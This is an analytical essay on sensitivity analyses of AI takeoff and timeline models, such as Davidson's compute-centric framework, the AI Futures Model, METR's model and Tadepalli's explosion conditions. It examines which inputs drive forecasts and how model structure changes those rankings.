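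The way the model divides speed into inputs also affects the ranking. The gap is a single input, while the speed of crossing it depends on at least four of the others in the list. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, gives low, middle and high values for both:

| | Fast takeoff | Median | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (orders of magnitude) | 1 | 3.5 | 8 |
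| Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Length of takeoff | about 0.5 years | about 3 years | about 16 years |

Varying only the gap gives a takeoff of 0.8 to 6.2 years, and varying only how fast AI research accelerates gives 1.8 to 7 years, an almost equally wide range. The returns to software research and the parallelisation penalty rank below the gap partly because each accounts for only some of the uncertainty about that speed. A planner who wants a few broad factors should probably give the speed of AI research acceleration the same weight as the gap.

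### A smaller gap can delay full automation

A smaller gap shortens takeoff. It can also delay the end of takeoff, because AI that is useful for research arrives later and has less time to help.

The simplified model from earlier shows why, once AI's help is included. Suppose fully capable AI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, as before. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and 2.5 times as fast after that:

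| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Years of takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.8 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

Without AI's help, all three rows would end at 20 years. Davidson concludes that avoiding fully capable AI until 2060 probably requires both very high training requirements and a narrow gap. Because of AI's help, a narrow gap is the aggressive setting for takeoff but the conservative one for the date of fully capable AI, so a single label on a tornado diagram can mislead a reader who is looking at the other outcome.

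However, the result depends on what the analyst holds fixed. In the table, she knows how hard full automation is and is unsure when AI will first become useful. If she instead knows that AI will do 20% of tasks in 12 years and is unsure how much harder the rest will be, gaps of one, four and eight orders of magnitude lead to full automation in 12.8, 15.2 and 18.4 years, so a smaller gap now brings the date forward. This second assumption becomes more natural as AI improves, because people can observe what AI already does but still have to guess how much harder the remaining tasks are.

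Critics have also objected to turning the first result into a general claim that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. Suppose someone widens the gap to seven orders of magnitude because she now thinks many tasks are hard to automate. The same evidence should make her think that unautomated tasks hold up research more and that extra thinking time helps less. If she changes all three settings and leaves the training requirement at 10³⁶, the model can give a slower takeoff and later full automation. Varying one input therefore doesn't show how the forecast should change in response to evidence that affects several inputs.

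A fast takeoff can therefore come early or late. Low training requirements lead to an early, fast takeoff, which is the dominant pattern in Davidson's Monte Carlo results, while a small gap leads to a late, fast one. A planner needs to decide which of these a "fast takeoff" scenario describes before she can say how much warning people would get.

### The gap and the training requirements move together

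The online version of the model has separate controls for training requirements and the gap, but some combinations are nearly impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With that requirement and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. By 2023, developers had completed a training run a thousand times that size, but AI could do far fewer than 20% of cognitive tasks.

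Kokotajlo therefore recommended lowering the gap as well, from four orders of magnitude to two. He also doubled the returns to software research, which he thought fitted the evidence better. With these settings, the model had AI automating 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by runaway progress in mid-2028, about 12 years earlier than the 2040 date under the standard settings. A diagram that varies one input at a time would not show this shift.

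In his Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson gave training requirements and the gap a medium correlation, because anything that makes the requirements for fully capable AI unusually high, such as having to train it on tasks that take months, may not apply to the easiest 20% of tasks. He also rejected any draw of the other inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. He thinks he may have set the correlations between inputs too high overall, which would make the extreme results too extreme.

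His comparison of dates treats the two inputs in the same way:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2050 |

The one-at-a-time ranking comes from varying the training requirement with the gap fixed, then the gap with the requirement fixed, although evidence about one usually bears on the other. The top two parameters are therefore hard to separate, and a planner could reasonably treat them as one factor, perhaps "how much harder the last tasks are than the first".

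Raising both inputs together can also have a side effect that the controls don't reveal. The model's code calculates the compute needed for 5%, 10% and 50% of tasks from the same two numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks the hardest tasks will need 1,000 times more compute than she used to, but hasn't changed her mind about the easiest 20%. She raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven:

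| Share of tasks AI can do | FLOP needed before the change | FLOP needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The hard tasks have become harder, as intended, but the easiest have become about ten times easier, and investors in the model ramp up spending about two and a half years sooner. When a critic rewrote this part of the code so that changes above 20% no longer affected the easier tasks, the same update gave a takeoff of 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they probably bunch together below it too. That is a sensible default, but the model has no setting that lets an analyst who disagrees change it.

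### Disputes about the inputs

The ranges for the top inputs rest on thin evidence, and the reviewers disputed how to combine it. Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude after considering several estimates. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans and animals suggest about two. If AI needs training on long projects to do every task but not to do the first 20%, the gap would exceed five.

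The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, who called the gap probably the model's most important input, objected to the averaging. Differences in brain size give at best a lower bound on the gap, because some human jobs are far harder for AI than others. Lower bounds of two and four orders of magnitude imply a gap of at least four, but averaging them gives three. The reviewer also thought that progress within one activity, such as Go, is weak evidence about the gap between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. If so, the gap is larger than Davidson's estimate and takeoff is slower. But the reviewer still expected a faster takeoff overall, because a new technique like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, could let AI cross the whole gap at once. The takeoff model can represent such a jump only as a very small gap.

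The objection about parallel research led to a disagreement about what the penalty for working in parallel means. A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argued that the penalty shouldn't apply when AI makes every researcher twice as fast, because that adds no researchers. Another noted that copies of an AI system can share what they learn almost instantly, which makes them less like a crowd of separate people. Both points suggest a milder penalty for AI labour than for human labour, but the model uses the same number for both.

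The penalty may not stay constant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds an input for how quickly new technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. The usual conclusion about runaway progress still holds if this limit rises at least as fast as the effective research effort, but it may not hold if the limit rises more slowly.

The model has no inputs for several of the review's other arguments. The review argues that training data could get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet, that 2020-era methods may never learn to reason abstractly however much compute developers add, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set progress back by 20 months. One commenter questioned how much these would matter, because he thought data and compute were already ample and better algorithms were the real constraint. He also expected new American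 chip factories to reduce the risk from Taiwan after a few years. Ranking the model's existing inputs can't settle these disputes, and a war over Taiwan would clearly be a candidate for a scenario axis.

### Which settings proved wrong

The 2023 settings gave full automation around 2040. A later update, written after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in 2024, changed two things. Newer measurements showed that effective compute in the largest training runs was growing about 12-fold a year, while the original settings implied about 2.5-fold. The update also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, and tried each change separately before combining them:

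| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years separately, but by about 11 together, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. After allowing for limits on spending, the update put the central case in 2027 or 2028, a cautious case in the mid-2030s and the average around 2030.

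If the update is right, the original estimate of the training requirement, the first-ranked input, was badly off. The new value is inferred, not measured. It assumes that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausibly 1% to 10%) and had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. It then relies on the model's own curve, which puts the effective compute needed for 100% of tasks six orders of magnitude above that needed for 1%. The revision therefore depends on the gap, the second-ranked input, which the update left unchanged in its central case. The update's cautious case widens the six-order distance to eight, which raises the training requirement and delays full automation. The update thus takes the second view of the gap described earlier, with today's AI as the fixed point.

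The case for lower requirements was already available in 2023, when Davidson's alternative simulation, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, gave a median date of 2034. Anyone who examined the low end of the top-ranked input's range would have anticipated most of the change.

The growth rate is harder to trace to the ranking. None of the seven inputs is a growth rate for investment, but the update raised the growth of training spending and of software research effort while leaving the returns to software research at 1.25. But the list ranks inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff, which changed much less than the date. The time between the investors' awakening and full automation fell from about four years to two or three. Davidson had already assumed that investment would surge once investors woke up, so faster growth before then mainly moves the whole takeoff earlier. He had also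 warned that his assumed 2.5-year doubling time for software was conservative, and that a more aggressive one would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

A planner who used the 2023 ranking to choose axes for the length of takeoff would have done reasonably well, but one who used it for timing would have missed a factor that shifts the date by about five years. The slides with the three takeoff cases already showed effective compute growing about tenfold a year over the previous decade, and gave three years as the median length of takeoff. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* had suggested running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. That test might have revealed that the starting growth rate was too low. Varying the inputs within their chosen ranges could not have revealed this if those ranges left out the true value.

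## Sensitivity analyses of models in which AI automates AI research

Three models published since December 2025 focus on one part of Davidson's framework, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each has a sensitivity analysis, but the analyses examine different outcomes. The AI Futures Project examines the dates of milestones and the time between them, METR examines the year in which AI does 99% of the research, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli examines whether runaway progress happens at all.

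### The loop and its threshold

In the simplest version of the loop, AI does all the research while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this speeds up or peters out depends on one input, the returns to software research (r), which ranked fourth in Davidson's analysis. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

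To double software efficiency again, researchers need 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last doubling took. By then the AI workforce is twice as large. If twice the workforce does twice the work, then

time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before it = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

An r above 1 produces a software intelligence explosion, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

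Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this kind of model. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), their estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. The formula gives very different outcomes for those values. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months and omits the adjustments that Davidson and Houlden make to their estimate.

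| Returns to software research | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 9,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 1.3 years |

The 9,000-year wait in this row means that software alone would not sustain progress. It is not a realistic forecast, because hardware would improve in the meantime. The range from 0.4 to 3.6 crosses a threshold, so its two ends describe different kinds of world, which is useful in a scenario axis. Current evidence doesn't establish which side of the threshold is right. Tadepalli lists published estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, so the answer depends partly on which field the analyst measures.

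### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model breaks this single number into many parts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs to the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project divides its forecast into three stages, but the same equations apply throughout.

**Automating coding.** The modellers begin with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They extrapolate its growth to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. This gives them the effective compute such a system requires, and they assume that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve to 100% at that point. Automated coding speeds up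 research less than proportionally, because on the default settings a hundred times as much coding labour has the effect of ten times as much, and researchers still need computing power for experiments.

**Automating research taste.** Taste here means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies it by the rate at which a project gets through experiments:

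research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, starting with the weakest. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans and makes all human researchers unnecessary.

**The intelligence explosion.** AI then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and, eventually, physical limits. The modellers ask whether better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, and they call this a taste-only singularity. The test has the same form as the formula above. One number, 0.248 at the median, measures how many doublings of taste come from each doubling of effective compute. Another, 0.315, measures how much harder ideas get to find. The ratio between successive doubling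 times is therefore

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

so in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. This is equivalent to an r of about 0.79, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, superintelligence can still arrive fairly soon because the model lets computing power grow during takeoff, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed.

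### Which inputs move the AI Futures forecasts

In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the modellers says that the five main sliders on the model's website correspond to the most influential inputs for both timelines and takeoff. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, singles out four inputs in his notes on the full sensitivity analysis, which he wrote after talking to the team.

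Three inputs strongly affect the date of the Automated Coder: how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, how long a doubling takes now, and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kwa also lists six inputs that could each stretch this period beyond six and a half years. One is the speed that research would reach with unlimited coding labour. It is on the list mainly because its value is so uncertain, with the modellers' 90% interval running from 2 to 201 times the present speed.

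The difficulty of horizon doublings has the largest effect. METR reports that it can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. On the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's two forecasters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if doublings keep getting easier and in 2034 if they don't. Shortening the doubling time to about four months, as in the recent trend, moves the second date from 2034 to 2030. A tornado diagram that varied only the difficulty would not show this change.

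Kokotajlo also doubts that he should keep the other inputs fixed when he makes such a change. If the horizon will never become infinite, then a horizon of a given length must mean something different, and the length that an Automated Coder needs should change too. That length is already disputed. Kwa thought that both 3 years and 125 years were far more than automation would need, and one of the modellers agreed about 125. If the horizon doubles every 131 to 196 days, it would take about two to three years to grow from 3 years to 125 years.

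The same discussion contains a useful test of why timeline inputs also affect takeoff. Kwa noticed that making doublings harder, by moving the slider from 0.90 to 1.00, lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four. One of the modellers suspected that the delay itself was responsible, because computing power grows more slowly in later years. He changed two different inputs until each gave almost the same start date:

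| Input changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each horizon doubling, raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time, raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |

Both takeoffs last four years and two months. He later added that these inputs also change how steeply coding automation rises, though he guessed that compute growth matters more. A ranking alone would have suggested that the time horizon is directly connected with takeoff speed, but much of its influence probably comes from changing when takeoff happens.

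Short timelines therefore tend to come with fast takeoffs in this model. Only 17% of all simulations have doublings that speed up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* forecast, but 35% of those with a superhuman coder by 2027 do. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because developers would have accumulated so much computing power by then. A planner who puts timing and speed on separate axes partly accepts his view.

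The group corrected its published comparisons in January 2026, which moved the superhuman coder slightly later and made takeoff slightly slower.

### A smaller model and a fairer test

METR's model has eight inputs, and Kwa describes the values he chose for them as educated guesses. For each value of an input, he ran the model many times, drawing the other inputs at random, and recorded the median year in which AI does 99% of AI research. The outside reviewer had asked Davidson for a similar analysis that used the mean instead of the median.

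Two inputs delay the date most.

The first parameter, β, measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. In the model, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to research output divided by S^β. Once software is a thousand times more efficient, maintaining the same growth rate takes 8 times as much research if β is 0.3, the low end of Kwa's range, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1, the high end.

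The other is the slowness of automation, written 1/v. It determines how much effective compute must grow for automation to rise from 50% to 73% of research tasks. Over Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2, the required growth is a factor of 4.5 to 67. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 such steps, or a factor of 1,000 to 240 million. The model begins with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. At those rates, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years at the low end of Kwa's range and 7.5 years at the high end, without any help from AI.

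The share of research that depends on labour instead of compute matters much less than one might expect. Kwa attributes this to both inputs growing quickly, because AI automation multiplies labour and chip purchases multiply compute.

Even the two most influential inputs have a limited effect on their own. With β at 0.9 the median date is 2034, and slow automation moves the median into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa concludes that much later dates need both inputs to be high. His chart can't show that combination because it varies one input at a time and averages over the other. A planner who wants a scenario in which AI research automates slowly should therefore set both inputs high.

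Kwa chose not to use time horizon, so the ranking has no inputs comparable to the time-horizon inputs at the top of the AI Futures list.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects to measuring AI research labour in a single unit. Such a measure implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output that AI gets per unit of compute on those tasks.

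Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but waits for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, which spreads it more thinly. A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R > 1

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

Growth rates are in log points a year, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

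| Symbol | Meaning | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in AI's output per unit of compute on a fixed set of tasks | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| g_R | Growth in research input, measured mainly by staff numbers at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| g_h | Growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s | Share of that growth due to better software instead of more compute | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
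| k | Tail index: how quickly research work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily more work on some tasks makes up for less on others | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The efficiency condition applies the same threshold, r > 1, to the cost of running AI. Each doubling of research effort has to make AI at least twice as efficient, or the efficiency gain won't be enough to produce the next doubling.

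For the capability condition, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Software improvements lengthen the horizon at the rate s × g_h. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, so the human-only share shrinks at the rate k × s × g_h. Halving that share doubles the maximum possible research if σ is 0 and multiplies it by almost six if σ is 0.61. Dividing the growth of this maximum by the growth of research input gives the return on effort.

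He drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from these ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli says the 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He doesn't think the data can support a precise probability. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, which makes efficiency the likelier bottleneck.

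### Why efficiency progress ranks first

Tadepalli used the pick-freeze method to estimate first-order indices for whether an explosion occurs. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in this outcome on average, an index of 0.45. The index is 0.11 for research input growth, 0.02 each for the tail index and the elasticity of substitution, 0.01 for the software share, and 0.00 for horizon growth.

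These add up to 0.61, and interactions account for the other 0.39. Tadepalli also reports that learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance. The separate indices of those five total 0.16, so interactions among them account for about 0.08. Interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs account for the remaining 0.31. Efficiency progress therefore has a total-order index of about 0.76, meaning that it contributes to about 76% of the variance, either alone or through interactions.

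An explosion happens in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. An explosion requires efficiency to grow faster than research input, whose growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15. In about 18% of draws, efficiency grows more slowly than 0.64, so an explosion is impossible whatever the other inputs are. In about 29%, efficiency grows faster than 1.15, so the efficiency condition always holds. The fastest fifth lies entirely within this group, so only the capability condition can prevent an explosion there, and that condition fails in 15% of all draws. When efficiency growth is between 0.64 and 1.15, growth in research input decides whether the efficiency condition holds.

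The inputs to capability matter only when efficiency improves fast enough, and even then changing one of them alone rarely changes the result. At the central values, capability returns are 3.45. Setting either σ or k to the bottom of its range reduces them to about 1.4, which is still enough for an explosion. Setting both to the bottom reduces them to 0.54 and prevents the explosion, which a one-at-a-time analysis would miss.

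Tadepalli concludes from the ranking that a regulator who wants to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency progress, because an explosion can't happen in the model if efficiency returns stay at or below 1. Lowering returns to 1 would take a reduction of about 6% from his central estimate of 1.07, but 60% from 2.52, the top of his 95% interval. Learning the rate of efficiency progress could therefore change a decision as well as an estimate, which a scenario axis should do.

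### One model, three rankings

Tadepalli publishes indices only for whether an explosion occurs. His ranges are also enough to rank the inputs for each of the two returns, and the arithmetic below does this by hand. On a logarithmic scale, where interactions disappear, both returns become sums:

ln(efficiency returns) = ln g_ν − ln g_R

ln(capability returns) = ln k + ln s + ln g_h − ln(1 − σ) − ln g_R

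Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, so the variances of the terms add up, and each input's share is its term's variance divided by the total. The variance of each term depends on the shape of the input's distribution.

- **Bell curve on a logarithmic scale.** The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Efficiency progress has a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.40, which gives 0.160. For horizon growth, a 95% interval from 1.57 to 2.36 implies a standard deviation of 0.104 and a variance of 0.011.
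- **Evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.** The variance is the squared width of the range divided by 12. For research input growth, the width is ln(1.15/0.64) = 0.586, which gives 0.029. For the tail index, it is ln(1.87/0.52) = 1.280, which gives 0.137.
- **Evenly spread on an ordinary scale.** The variance is the mean of the squared logarithm minus the square of the mean logarithm. For 1 − σ, which runs from 0.17 to 1, this is 0.631 − 0.406 = 0.225. For the software share, it is 0.055.

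The totals are 0.189 for efficiency returns and 0.456 for capability returns.

| Input | Variance of its term | Share for efficiency returns | Share for capability returns | Tadepalli's first-order index for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress (g_ν) | 0.160 | 85% | 0 | 45% |
| Research input growth (g_R) | 0.029 | 15% | 6% | 11% |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.225 | 0 | 49% | 2% |
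| Tail index (k) | 0.137 | 0 | 30% | 2% |
| Software share (s) | 0.055 | 0 | 12% | 1% |
| Horizon growth (g_h) | 0.011 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| Interactions | | 0 | 0 | 39% |

A variance of 0.189 implies a 95% interval for efficiency returns of about 0.46 to 2.51, close to the 0.45 to 2.52 from Tadepalli's simulation.

The elasticity of substitution accounts for half of the uncertainty about capability returns but almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, even though its range is the same in both columns. Most of that range puts capability returns well above 1, and the yes-or-no outcome doesn't depend on how far above 1 they are. Efficiency progress also accounts for a somewhat smaller share of the uncertainty about an explosion than of the uncertainty about capability returns, because efficiency returns of 1.5 and 2.5 lead to the same outcome.

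Which column to use depends on the planner's question. Someone deciding whether to prepare for runaway progress should build scenarios around efficiency progress. For someone who already expects rapid efficiency gains, only the capability condition is in doubt, so the elasticity and the tail index are the natural candidates for axes. The elasticity describes how badly the tasks AI can't do hold up research, and the tail index describes how much research consists of long projects. Davidson's sixth-ranked input described much the same thing as the elasticity.

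### How much the ranges decide

All three rankings depend on input ranges based on weak data. Tadepalli says no estimate of the elasticity exists for AI research, so he borrows its range from models of the wider economy and studies of computing power in experiments. Narrowing the elasticity's range to 0.17–0.83, as in one of those models, reduces its share of the uncertainty about capability returns only from 49% to 45%. His central value for the tail index comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took over one hour lowers the index from 1.31 to 0.52, the bottom of its range, so part of the index's high share comes from an arbitrary cut-off.

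The range for efficiency progress is probably too narrow. Tadepalli combines four estimates: 1.17 from falling prices for running AI, 0.99 from training language models, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study that counted only improvements that work equally well at any scale. He gives the price-based estimate half the weight. But he sets the width of the range by averaging each source's own uncertainty, so the disagreement between the sources doesn't widen it. His range of 0.42 to 2.02 excludes the lowest estimate.

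If he instead treated the four as rival answers and drew from one of them each time, the variance of the logarithm would rise from 0.16 to about 1.0, and efficiency progress would account for about 97% of the uncertainty about efficiency returns. This wider range would strengthen the ranking, but the efficiency condition would still hold in roughly 57% of draws, close to his headline 56%.

The range for research input growth is harder to choose. Tadepalli measures the growth of staff at leading AI companies, but he notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. With that figure, efficiency returns would be 4.4 instead of 1.07. One reason to use it is that several of his efficiency estimates reflect work done across the field, and some go back to 2012, well before the companies' recent hiring. If the range extended down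 to 0.21, research input growth would account for 60% of the uncertainty about efficiency returns, and efficiency progress for 40%. Research input growth would also account for the largest share of the uncertainty about capability returns, at 36%, compared with 33% for the elasticity.

With both changes, efficiency progress would again rank first for efficiency returns, at about 81%, so its top rank is fairly secure as long as the range reflects how much the sources disagree. Research input growth looks minor in Tadepalli's indices largely because he decided whose research to count before running the simulation. A planner should check that choice before leaving research input growth off the list of candidate axes.

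## How a model's structure decides which inputs look important

An analyst can change how a model's inputs rank in importance while keeping every input's range the same, by adding a factor, splitting one in two, or combining the same factors with a different equation. Uncertainty about such choices is called structural uncertainty. Tornado diagrams and Sobol indices can't reveal it because both are calculated with the model's structure held fixed.

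### Factors the model leaves out

A sensitivity analysis gives no bar or index to a factor outside the model, because that factor has no range to vary. In Tadepalli's model, compute means only the chips that run AI researchers. Developers also need chips to train new models and run experiments, and a shortage of either could prevent a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli says his model doesn't cover these cases, and he calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

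His published results are enough for a rough estimate of what the omission does to the ranking. Let p be the 49% of his draws that produce an explosion, and let q be the chance that experiment compute is plentiful enough to allow one, whatever the other inputs are. An explosion then happens in a share pq of draws, and the first-order indices become

index of experiment compute = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

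new index of any other input = old index × q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

If q is 50%, experiment compute has an index of 0.32, and the index for efficiency progress falls from 0.45 to 0.15. The two indices are equal when q is about 68%. So anyone who thinks the chance that experiment compute blocks an explosion is above about one in three should rank that question above efficiency progress, which Tadepalli ranks first.

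The AI Futures Model has gaps of a different kind. It assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, so it can't represent a data shortage separately. It also leaves out AI that designs or manufactures chips, and the automation of the wider economy. Eli Lifland, who makes the model's forecasts with Kokotajlo, uses his judgment to adjust for these gaps. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He also raised the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly to account for hardware and the wider economy.

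Corrections to a model's forecasts can go in opposite directions. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model does, and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. A ranking of the model's 33 inputs would omit the factors behind both corrections.

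### Splitting one factor into two

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent premises: alignment fails, governments respond too slowly, and containment fails. The variances of their logarithms are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. On a logarithmic scale, each premise's share of the uncertainty is its variance divided by the total, 0.60. Now suppose another modeller divides the alignment premise into "training methods fail" and "testing misses the failure", each with a variance of 0.15:

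| Premise | Share before the split | Share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50% | 25% for training, 25% for testing |
| Government response | 33% | 33% |
| Containment | 17% | 17% |

Government response now ranks first, although there is no new information and the total uncertainty is the same. Merging premises can also change the order. If the modeller had kept alignment as one premise and combined the other two into "society fails to cope", the two factors would have tied at 50%.

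This result assumes the two halves are independent. If their correlation is ρ and their combined variance is unchanged, each half has a first-order index of 25% × (1 + ρ). Each half therefore outranks government response again when ρ is above one-third.

People may also give wider ranges after a split. If experts give each half the same variance they gave the whole, 0.30, the two halves together account for 67% of the uncertainty instead of 50%. A modeller who breaks down the topic she knows best can therefore lower the ranking of its parts while making the topic as a whole look more important.

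The AI 2027 forecasters split a factor in this way when they rebuilt their takeoff model. The old version had a single number for diminishing returns to AI research. In the new one, whether progress speeds up depends on three inputs: how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second of these still has the most influence on the length of takeoff. An input that still ranks first after a split is unlikely to rank there only because several factors were grouped together.

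### When the weaker of two conditions decides

A project has two stages. The first has a speed between 1 and 3 and the second a speed between 4 and 12, so both are uncertain by a factor of three. If the outcome is the product of the two speeds, each stage accounts for half of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. If the slower stage sets the pace, the first stage accounts for all of it. The second looks irrelevant because its lowest speed is above the first's highest. If the first stage sped up to between 12 and 36, the second would set the pace and account for all of the uncertainty.

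Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion work like the second case, because the lower of the two returns determines whether one occurs. At his central values, the capability returns would have to fall by two-thirds to become the lower of the two. This is the main reason the inputs that affect only capability have such small indices.

Suppose instead, with the same six inputs and ranges, that strength in one return could make up for weakness in the other, so that their geometric mean decided the outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the elasticity of substitution would account for 32% of the uncertainty, efficiency progress for 23%, the tail index for 19% and research input growth for 16%. Part of the change comes from measuring a size instead of a yes-or-no outcome. But even if the weaker-return rule were used to measure a size, the elasticity would almost certainly rank well below efficiency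 progress, because the efficiency returns are usually the lower of the two.

The policy advice changes too. If a regulator held the efficiency returns at 1, as Tadepalli suggests, the geometric mean at his central values would be 1.86, and the explosion would still happen.

Tadepalli has a good argument that neither kind of progress is enough alone, but he derives his rule for the long run. Before then, the pace of research depends on both returns, and the weaker one gradually comes to determine it. A planner interested in the next few years shouldn't dismiss the capability inputs just because their sensitivity indices for the eventual outcome are small.

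### The same event with different causes

Davidson and Houlden's forecast of a software intelligence explosion rests mainly on trends in efficiency, meaning how much less compute AI needs over time to reach the same performance. They adjust their efficiency estimate upwards because AI also gets better at a given level of compute, and they express all progress as an increase in the number of parallel AI workers.

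The AI Futures Project considers that unit unnatural and models the quality of research taste instead. It estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various measures. Taste would have to improve about 27% faster than the group's median estimate to cause runaway progress by itself, whereas Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is already past the threshold for runaway progress.

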